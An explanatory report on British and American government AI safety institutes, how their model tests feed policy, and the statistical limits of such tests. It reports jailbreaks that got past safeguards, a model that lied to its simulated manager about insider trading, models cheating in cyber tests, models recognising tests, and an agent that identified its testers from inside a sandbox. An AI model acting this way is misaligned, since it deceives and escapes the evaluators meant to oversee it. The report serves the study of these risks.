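# Government AI safety institutes: how their test results are meant to shape policy, and what developers are expected to fix before wide release

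## What is a government AI safety institute, and what does it test?

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. The two oldest are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test models from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often before public release. Governments want the results to inform law and policy, and they expect developers to address the risks found in testing before releasing a model widely.

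The institutes concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The same model can draft a letter, write software and answer questions about virology, and its developer did not build it for any one of those tasks. Testers must therefore first find out what the model can do, whereas an engineer testing a brake already knows its use.

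### Why governments wanted their own tests

Until 2023, AI companies did most of this testing themselves. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2023) objected that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the companies' results, and that developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality. The department also argued that only governments can run tests bearing on national security, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on a chemical weapon would work, for example, an evaluator has to know what does work, and states guard that information closely. Both arguments served a broader aim, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

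However, outsiders cannot fully check a government test that relies on secret knowledge, just as they could not fully check a company's test. In a statement of its approach issued three months after its launch, the AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, said that it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and that it aimed to publish only a selection of results. The public still has to take much of the institute's work on trust, although the institute, unlike a company, has no product to sell.

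### AISI and CAISI

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, several governments and leading AI companies also recognised the importance of working together on testing. AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up earlier that year, and had two dozen researchers by February 2024. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

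The AI Security Institute (AISI) is still part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It now says it has £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its research covers cyber misuse, the strength of safeguards, whether models behave as intended, and whether they could evade human control. It also studies subjects further from national security, such as how AI might sway people's views.

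The American body dates from the same month. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, established under President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Although the tone changed, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged the centre's primary role to be more or less the same.

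CAISI was renamed again in the autumn of 2026, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change followed President Donald Trump's order that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", which Tom's Hardware described in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. Earlier agreements and assessments still carry the name CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre also examines foreign rivals' models for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. Another of its tasks is to guard American technology against foreign regulation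 that Washington considers burdensome, which AISI's description of its own work does not include.

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, FedScoop reported in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer, in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, estimated that Britain's AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The one-eighth estimate fits AISI's current £66 million better, since six times CAISI's funding would be only $60 million. A bill before the House of Representatives would establish CAISI in law with $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

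The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and the director of NIST took over as acting head, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. In November ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's ties to the White House had also grown closer, with staff informally reporting to a White House office. The centre had nonetheless completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that developers had not released.

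Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea also have institutes, and France works through Inria, its national research institute for digital science. The AI Security Institute announced partnerships with Inria and the US and Canadian institutes in the first half of 2024. Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The wider group meets as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In February 2026 the network set out where its members agree on how to run evaluations and which questions remain open.

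### Four kinds of test

AISI's 2024 statement lists four evaluation techniques. Some take much more work than others, and the quicker ones help evaluators decide where to use the more intensive ones.

The cheapest kind of test is the automated question set. Evaluators write questions in a field that matters for safety, put them to several models and compare the scores. AISI's researchers did this with 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Question sets can also test for social effects. When AISI's evaluators told a model that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, it recommended a career as a diplomat 93% of the time, compared with 13% when the parents were described as less affluent. A more recent example is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI produced in partnership with CAISSI to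 help government agencies judge a model's risks (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). AISI called such sets broad but shallow. A model that knows the textbook answer may still be poor at guiding someone through laboratory work.

Red-teaming is a deeper test in which specialists spend time probing what a model knows and trying to break its safeguards, the measures that prevent or limit harmful use. AISI and the company Faculty AI tried a range of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Basic prompts worked immediately. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours, and fairly low-skilled users could carry them out. In some cases the testers didn't need a jailbreak because the safeguards never triggered. The models tested were from 2023, so the results are weak evidence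 of how well a current model's safeguards would hold.

A human uplift study measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do with existing tools. In a simple design, one group of novices attempts a task with the model and another attempts it with internet search alone, and the difference between their results is the uplift. In early work with Trail of Bits, a security company, AISI broke a cyberattack down into discrete tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or extracting data, and scored language models on each task against expert performance. The scores rested on expert judgement, and no comparison group worked without a model, so the result was an informed estimate of uplift rather than a measurement. AISI concluded that a model might make a novice faster or more capable on a limited number of tasks. It also found that models and web search often gave people much the same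 information. The models' advantage was in coaching and troubleshooting, but they were wrong often enough that a novice might end up worse off.

Agent evaluations test AI systems that plan and act over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. For the Bletchley summit, AISI showed work by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. The evaluators gave an agent a single instruction, to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered as the target. The agent drew up a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but it failed to finish setting up an account to send the email from or a fake university website to capture the password. AISI concluded that agents of the time regularly got stuck. That conclusion now looks out of date, because in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company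 that hosts AI models and tools.

Agent tests can show what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Apollo Research, another of AISI's partners, had a model manage a share portfolio for a simulated firm. It told the model that insider trading was illegal, pressured it over the firm's losses, and then gave it a tip about a coming merger. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied when its simulated manager asked about inside information. AISI presented this as a demonstration of a single case and made no claim about how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

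### Capability and safeguards

Safeguard tests measure how well protections such as refusal training and filters hold up, while capability tests measure what a model is able to do at all. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous bacterium, the refusal counts as a success in a safeguard test, but it is almost useless in a capability test because the evaluators cannot tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or withheld it.

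Evaluators often test models with the safeguards reduced or removed. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release on new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, says that developers frequently supply such versions so that CAISI can thoroughly examine national-security capabilities. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. AISI's jailbreaking results are another reason to test this way. If a patient amateur can get past the safeguards in an afternoon, the model's underlying capability is a fair guide to what a determined attacker will obtain.

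To test the safeguards themselves, evaluators instead need a version with the protections that ordinary users will meet, or the closest version the developer has ready before launch. A headline about what a model did in government testing can therefore be hard to interpret without knowing which version the evaluators had. Alarming answers from a model with its safeguards removed show what it knows, but customers may not be able to get the same answers from the finished product.

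### What the institutes do not claim to be

AISI has disclaimed authority from the start. In 2024 it described itself as "not a regulator" but a "secondary check", and said it was "ultimately not responsible for release decisions". It also said that its goal was not to designate any system as "safe", and it did not guarantee that its feedback to developers was accurate. It could not test every model, so it chose models by their estimated risk, using rough indicators such as the computing power used in training and how widely the developer planned to make the model available. AISI's founding paper called safety a responsibility shared between developers and deployers of AI systems, and noted that developers have a duty to test their systems and the technical means to reduce the risks.

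CAISI is in a similar position. Developers submit models under voluntary agreements, and NIST says it hopes for "voluntary product improvements". According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the centre.

What the institutes' work can oblige anyone to do therefore depends on the kind of rule behind it. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and the House bill on CAISI would become one if Congress passed it and the president signed it. A regulation is a binding rule that a minister or agency makes under powers granted by statute. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no statute requires a company to make, such as leading AI companies' promise to the Biden administration to share details of their models with the new institute. Soft law is a broader term for guidance, commitments and stated expectations that influence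 conduct but are not directly enforceable. A government's expectation that a developer will fix a dangerous flaw before release is soft law unless a statute or regulation makes it binding.

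## By what route is a test result supposed to reach policy?

Evaluators test a selected model and report their findings to the developer and to ministers, security agencies and regulators. The government may publish some of these findings. A minister, a regulator or a legislature may then change the rules that developers follow or the powers that officials have over them.

Neither the British nor the American government has set out in statute how test results should reach policy. The British route comes mainly from *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's February 2024 response to a public consultation. The American route is based on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

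### The British route

AISI chooses which models to test, but it needs the developer's agreement to test a model before release. Leading companies have pledged to give it priority access. The details of its methods stay confidential.

In its response, the UK government said that when a test reveals a potentially dangerous capability, AISI will, "where appropriate", engage the developer on "suitable safety mitigations", and will work with the government's existing arrangements for managing AI risks and regulating AI. A mitigation is any step that lowers a risk found in testing, such as retraining the model, adding a filter or restricting who may use it. AISI therefore decides whether to raise a problem with the developer, who decides what to do about it. The government set no deadline for a fix and gave AISI no power to delay a release while the two sides talk.

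Ministers should hear about a serious finding quickly, because AISI is part of a government department. The government hoped that evaluations would act as an early warning system. It also wanted AISI's work to feed into a central assessment of AI risks, and planned a risk register for the whole economy and a continuing review of gaps in regulators' powers. AISI was to set up voluntary channels for sharing information with policymakers, companies, foreign partners and the public. Because sharing is voluntary, AISI chooses what each of them learns, including which results the public sees.

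Regulators are harder to fit into this route. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of the UK's approach, describes a British policy of regulating AI where people use it and leaving that work to existing regulators in their own fields. A general-purpose model spans many fields without fitting neatly into any of them. The UK government illustrated the difficulty with a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier. The supplier built the tool on a foreign company's model, which was trained on biased employment data, and the tool unfairly rejects a candidate. Equality law can usually be applied to the accountancy firm, but it is harder to apply to the supplier or the foreign company.

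AISI's evaluators may know exactly what is wrong with a model, but the regulator they tell may have clear powers only over the businesses that use it. The government has acknowledged that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules on the companies that build the most powerful systems.

### What a result could contribute to a new law

To address that gap, the government suggested a possible future law for the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It proposed thresholds for deciding which models the law would cover, which could change as the technology advanced. The initial thresholds would combine the amount of computing power used to train a model with the model's scores on capability tests in areas where high capability brings high risk. The government thought this combination could predict a model's abilities reasonably well, at least for now.

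Under a law of this kind, test scores would help determine who had legal duties. Who was covered would also depend on how the law combined the two measures. If a model had to exceed both thresholds, a developer that built a dangerous model cheaply would be exempt. If exceeding either were enough, the law would also cover expensive models that had shown no dangerous ability. The government did not settle the question and asked experts what a "compound threshold" should look like.

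In its response, the government also suggested that testing before release could affect how a developer was allowed to release a model and which risk-prevention steps it had to take first. This is the closest the response comes to requiring developers to fix problems found in testing, and the government offered it only as a possibility.

Before it would legislate at all, the government wanted to satisfy itself on five points. Tests can help with some of them.

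| Condition for legislating | What test results can contribute | What ministers would have to settle in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Existing mitigations are no longer adequate | Whether models have a dangerous capability and how long their safeguards withstand attack | How much risk the country should accept |
| The government has identified a targeted intervention | Whether a particular fix works when evaluators test the model again | Whether a law could require the fix without burdening harmless products |
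| Ministers are not confident that all relevant parties will carry out voluntary measures effectively | Whether the developers that submit models go on to fix them | What the developers that stay away are doing |
| Existing legal powers cannot deal with the risk | A description of the harm, which lawyers can compare with those powers | What the law already allows |
| Binding measures would reduce the risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition | How far a measure lowers the risk in the models tested | What the measure would cost, and whether it would shut out smaller firms |

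Because the government wanted all five, even a frightening test result would not be enough on its own to prompt a bill. Suppose AISI found that several leading models could break into a company's network unaided. Ministers could reply that the criminal law already covers hacking, or that the developers had promised to add safeguards. Either reply might be right, and more capability tests could not refute it. Ministers could learn more about whether voluntary measures were working from a long record of tests, fixes and retests, but only for the companies that took part.

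The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, complained that the conditions were "extremely broadly defined" and gave the government no clear target. It asked for a roadmap with deadlines, including one for the government to publish more detailed thinking on legislation. Broad conditions leave ministers free to respond to a danger that nobody predicted, but they also leave AISI's evaluators unable to say which test result would count as grounds for a law.

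Rishi Sunak's government expected that every country would eventually need legislation, but it waited because it feared that rules written too early would miss the real risks, go out of date or stifle innovation. It also acknowledged that competition between AI companies could weaken voluntary promises. That government left office in July 2024, and its views do not bind its successors.

### What the American order provides

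Executive Order 14409 is narrower than the British plan. Its testing provisions, in section 3, cover a model's ability to carry out advanced cyber operations but leave out biology, chemistry and the other subjects that AISI studies. A Hoover Institution paper describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump withdrew.

In the United States, security agencies are involved from the start. Trump told the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, acts for the Department of War. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director sets the threshold, also secret, at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials share their assessments with developers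 and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn how close its model came to the threshold or which tests it did well on.

A developer first asks whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the computer security of critical infrastructure such as power and water.

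Press accounts often describe the 30 days differently. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote of access before "public release", and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) described companies sharing models before releasing them to the public. The difference matters when a developer releases a model in stages. Suppose it plans to give the model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else on 1 April. Under the order's wording, government access could begin as early as 30 January, before the banks get the model. If the 30 days counted back from public release, government access could begin no earlier than 2 March, after the banks already had it. The order sets 30 days as a maximum and sets no minimum.

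Under Section 3, developers are asked to give access to their models, but not to fix anything or strengthen safeguards. The section has no procedure for handling a model that alarms the evaluators and does not provide for a second test. Nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, which rules out one obvious remedy.

The order does provide for repairs to other people's software. Section 2 creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which agencies and companies find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate the patches. It also directs the government to help bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The reasoning seems to be that a model good at finding flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and that defenders should have it first. This could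 reduce the harm from a dangerous model without changing the model, provided defenders can patch their systems before attackers get a similar one.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for members of Congress, said the voluntary scheme could miss a risk if a major developer declined to take part, the government defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the problem. It also warned that collecting sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems would make those systems a tempting target for hackers.

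### A framework the public cannot read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and the White House said they met the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The White House did not plan to publish it.

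Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. A closed-source model is one that the developer keeps and lets customers use. The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Trump's order does not exclude open models, and it uses a cyber threshold to decide which models are covered. The reported definition is therefore narrower than the order because it leaves out open models, and possibly wider because national security risks may include more than cyber risks.

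During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with restricted access and detailed logs of who had used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives evaluators a better idea of what customers will get, including the safeguards, but leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the evaluators find.

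The secrecy covers more than the order required. The order classifies the benchmarking process, and Axios reported that the threshold is also classified, but the order does not classify the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" material merely because it was unclassified. Keeping the tests secret is defensible, because a published benchmark would help developers train for it and show foreign governments what American agencies can measure. Those reasons apply less clearly to the rules on confidentiality or the criteria for choosing partners.

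Those criteria matter to companies that want early access, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that much of the industry did not know them. Smaller developers also have trouble planning for a review whose terms their larger competitors have read. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished on 13 October, and that one of the unknowns was whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would affect AISI directly, since most of the leading developers are American.

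Conner also calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that it is voluntary in name only. They object more to the government's conduct than to the order's text. In the month Trump signed the order, his administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market temporarily. Section 3 creates no licence, but it leaves the government's existing powers in place.

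### Who checks the NSA?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark measures the wrong thing, no outside expert can notice. Liu also objects that the order gives no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can assess whether a company deserves to be one.

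The order is slightly less specific than Liu's account. Three departments develop the benchmark, and the sentence that gives the "determination" to the NSA director could cover only the threshold or also the decision on each model. The criticism holds on either reading, because the NSA both helps write the test and sets the pass mark, and the order names nobody outside the government to check the agency's work.

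Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They already have secure buildings and staff who can evaluate AI systems, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners.

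An extra assessor would take time out of a review that lasts at most 30 days. Liu thinks this is manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. But those contracts also make the centres an imperfect check on the NSA, which is part of the defence department. The centres would be well placed to catch a technical mistake, but might be less willing to tell their main customer that its threshold was too high.

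### Where American findings go next

CAISSI, formerly CAISI, also tests models under agreements with developers, an arrangement that predates the order and continues alongside it. The agreements cover biological and chemical risks as well as cyber ones, but the Congressional Research Service noted that the early ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not provide for telling the public about the tests. The centre also has a role in the new framework, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, though section 3 of the order mentions only its parent, NIST, as a body to consult.

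In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, CNA reported, citing The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whom the NSA director must also consult on covered models. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move would bring evaluators closer to the people who make AI policy. Critics quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) fear that it would also make it easier to alter or mute an unwelcome finding. Outsiders would struggle to tell if that happened, because the centre has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped.

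In the United States, no federal regulator is in place to turn a test finding into a rule, so findings are most likely to lead to guidance. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), companies should limit what an agent can reach, prepare ways to shut it down quickly, and assume that agents will often find and exploit gaps in their controls.

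A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, might also use test findings. Trump announced it on 4 October, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is a separate promise by six companies to control and audit their own models. In December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a compliance review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An independent committee of each company's board would do that review, so it would stay inside the companies.

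### One finding on both routes

Suppose a developer is preparing to release a closed model, and government evaluators discover that it can find an unknown flaw in hospital-records software and write a program to exploit it. The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, but a jailbreak gets past the refusals within two hours.

In Britain, AISI would tell the developer about the jailbreak and discuss a stronger filter or a more limited release. It would also inform its department and probably the National Cyber Security Centre, which could warn the software's maker. The regulator responsible for patient data could press hospitals to install the patch, though it would have trouble regulating the model's developer. Ministers could add the case to their evidence that existing mitigations were inadequate, one of the five conditions for a law. Meanwhile, the developer could fix the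 model, delay it or release it on schedule. AISI might eventually publish a general account that left out the flaw and the jailbreak.

In the United States, the developer would first ask whether the model was covered, and the NSA would compare its benchmark results with the secret threshold. If the model passed the threshold, the government could examine it for up to 30 days and then help choose the next partners to receive it, perhaps including companies that protect hospital networks. The clearinghouse would confirm the flaw and coordinate the patch. Officials might well tell the developer about the jailbreak, and a sensible developer would deal with it, but the order provides for neither step, so the model's weakness could remain even if the hospitals got safer software.

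In a similar real case in December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director responded to discoveries that American developers had made with their latest models and reported to the government. The discoveries affect the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies assessed them with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat. In a public statement, summarised in The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), they called on government and industry to upgrade their systems faster, but did not specify which encryption was affected. The findings reached policymakers because the companies disclosed them, so the case is better evidence of how agencies respond to a danger than of whether their own tests would have found it.

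The two routes differ more if the imaginary model helps with a pathogen instead of a cyberattack. AISI would handle that finding much as it would the hospital flaw. In the United States, the order's benchmark would not measure the capability. CAISI might find it under its own agreement with the developer, and the unpublished framework might cover it as a national security risk. If the developer planned to let anyone download the model, AISI could still examine it, because the British government included open systems in the institute's remit. The American framework, as Axios described it, would exclude the model.

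## How far can a test result support a decision about a model?

On both routes, officials act on what evaluators tell them a model can do, and evaluators can be much surer that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can do so under the test conditions, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time.

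### The Mythos Preview tests

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, illustrate what a success can establish. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test, the first of which is capture-the-flag challenges, where a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. However, each challenge tests particular skills in isolation, while a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across several machines.

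AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out a complete attack. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It completed the attack three times, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

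Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office IT part of the network, so AISI learned little about how well the model could attack industrial equipment.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

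Both simulations were easier than many real targets. The attacker started with access to a small network that had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and there was no penalty for setting off an alert. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing models against active defenders, and AISI is now developing simulations that include them.

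### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts are too few to show that the step from 3 completions to 6 reflects a doubling of the underlying success rate. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit a result reasonably well. It runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 of 10, and from about 26% to 88% for 6 of 10. For the first result, a model with an underlying rate of 7% would complete the attack three or more times in ten only about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a rate of 65% would complete it three times or fewer about as rarely.

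The two intervals overlap heavily. If the checkpoints were equally capable and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, chance alone would split the successes at least as unevenly as six and three about 37% of the time. The results on The Last Ones therefore don't establish an improvement. AISI had other evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger, including its completions of Cooling Tower, so an improvement is likely, but its size is much less certain.

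For some decisions, the exact success rate hardly matters. One genuine completion shows that the model can carry out the attack, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. With a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one completion. Even with a 7% rate, the chance would be about 30%. The attacker's odds might be worse on a real network, because a failed attempt could alert the defenders.

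The intervals also cover only the chance variation between repeated runs of the same test. The Last Ones is a single network, and AISI could run a thousand attempts at it and still not know how the model would do on a network with a different design.

Safeguards that block every attack in a test may still fail at a low rate. Suppose evaluators try 100 independent jailbreaks against a model and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 3%, the chance of this result would be 0.97^100, or just under 5%, so a rate of about 3% is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% standard. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the approximate upper limit on the success rate when no attempt succeeds is three divided by the number of attempts.

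A 3% failure rate would let through 3,000 of every 100,000 harmful requests. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the evaluators would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Those trials would also have to be independent, which 100 rewordings of one jailbreak are not. Real attackers are harder still to defend against because they share the methods that work.

### Why a failure is hard to interpret

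Elicitation means getting a model to use abilities it already has. Evaluators can write better instructions, give the model tools such as a command line, or have it produce several answers and choose the best. They can also put it inside a scaffold, which is software that guides it through repeated rounds of work. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. An evaluator who skips them may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

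A test result also depends on the token budget for each attempt. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the institute's narrower cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and no model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million, it would have seen no model take over the network. AISI treats a score that is still rising when the test stops as a lower bound on what the model can do.

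More computing can raise scores a lot on one benchmark and very little on another. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, raising it from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

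When a model's performance has stopped rising with more tokens, evaluators have better grounds for treating a failure as evidence that the model can't do the task, although it might still succeed with a different scaffold. On The Last Ones, the April checkpoint of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer checkpoint levelled off before that, and on average it did not complete every step.

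A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes refusals and faulty tool use found in a review of 6,390 test transcripts. Evaluators may also unknowingly test a degraded copy of the model, for instance one that a hosting company has compressed to save money. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap.

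Elicitation can also overstate a model's abilities. If evaluators keep adjusting their instructions on the same questions they use for the final score, the instructions may work only on those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a rough guide, setting aside 20% to 30% of the questions for the final measurement.

A successful test run also needs checking because models sometimes take prohibited shortcuts, such as looking up the answer online or attacking the test software. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Mythos Preview attempted such shortcuts in 7.8% of cyber test runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%. AISI said in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and knew of no published result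 that a successful shortcut had inflated.

### Time, access and the version tested

This checking takes time, and evaluators often have little of it before a release. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes three levels of testing. A light, automated round takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report. If the results are worrying, one to two weeks of standard testing follow, with hand-tailored elicitation and some expert red-teaming. The most intensive level takes several weeks and can include human uplift studies.

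Testing a model that needed all three levels could easily take the full 30 days that the American order allows. AISI saves time by designing its tests and drafting its reports before it receives a model, but it can't prepare elicitation in advance because what works on one model may not work on the next. Tests run in a short window are therefore more likely to understate a model's abilities than to overstate them.

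Evaluators also need the right access. AISI asked for both the version intended for release and a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wanted to switch safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), and talk to the staff who knew it best.

AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the developer plans to release. This would give evaluators more time, but AISI acknowledged that nobody had settled how similar the two models must be. AISI also noted that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. For example, a decision based on the April checkpoint of Mythos Preview would have relied on a model that could not complete Cooling Tower, but by May AISI had a version that could.

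The software around the model can change as well. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* advises evaluators to match their tests to the setting where people will use a system. A chatbot that can only answer questions carries different risks from the same model with access to a company's email. In another cyber exercise, AISI turned on internet access and turned off the developers' filters to see what the models could do. It said these conditions did not reflect how the public gets the models.

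### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes AISI staff, reports that frontier models can often do this. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results may not predict how it will behave in use.

Hiding the signs of a test from an AI agent is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described placing an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

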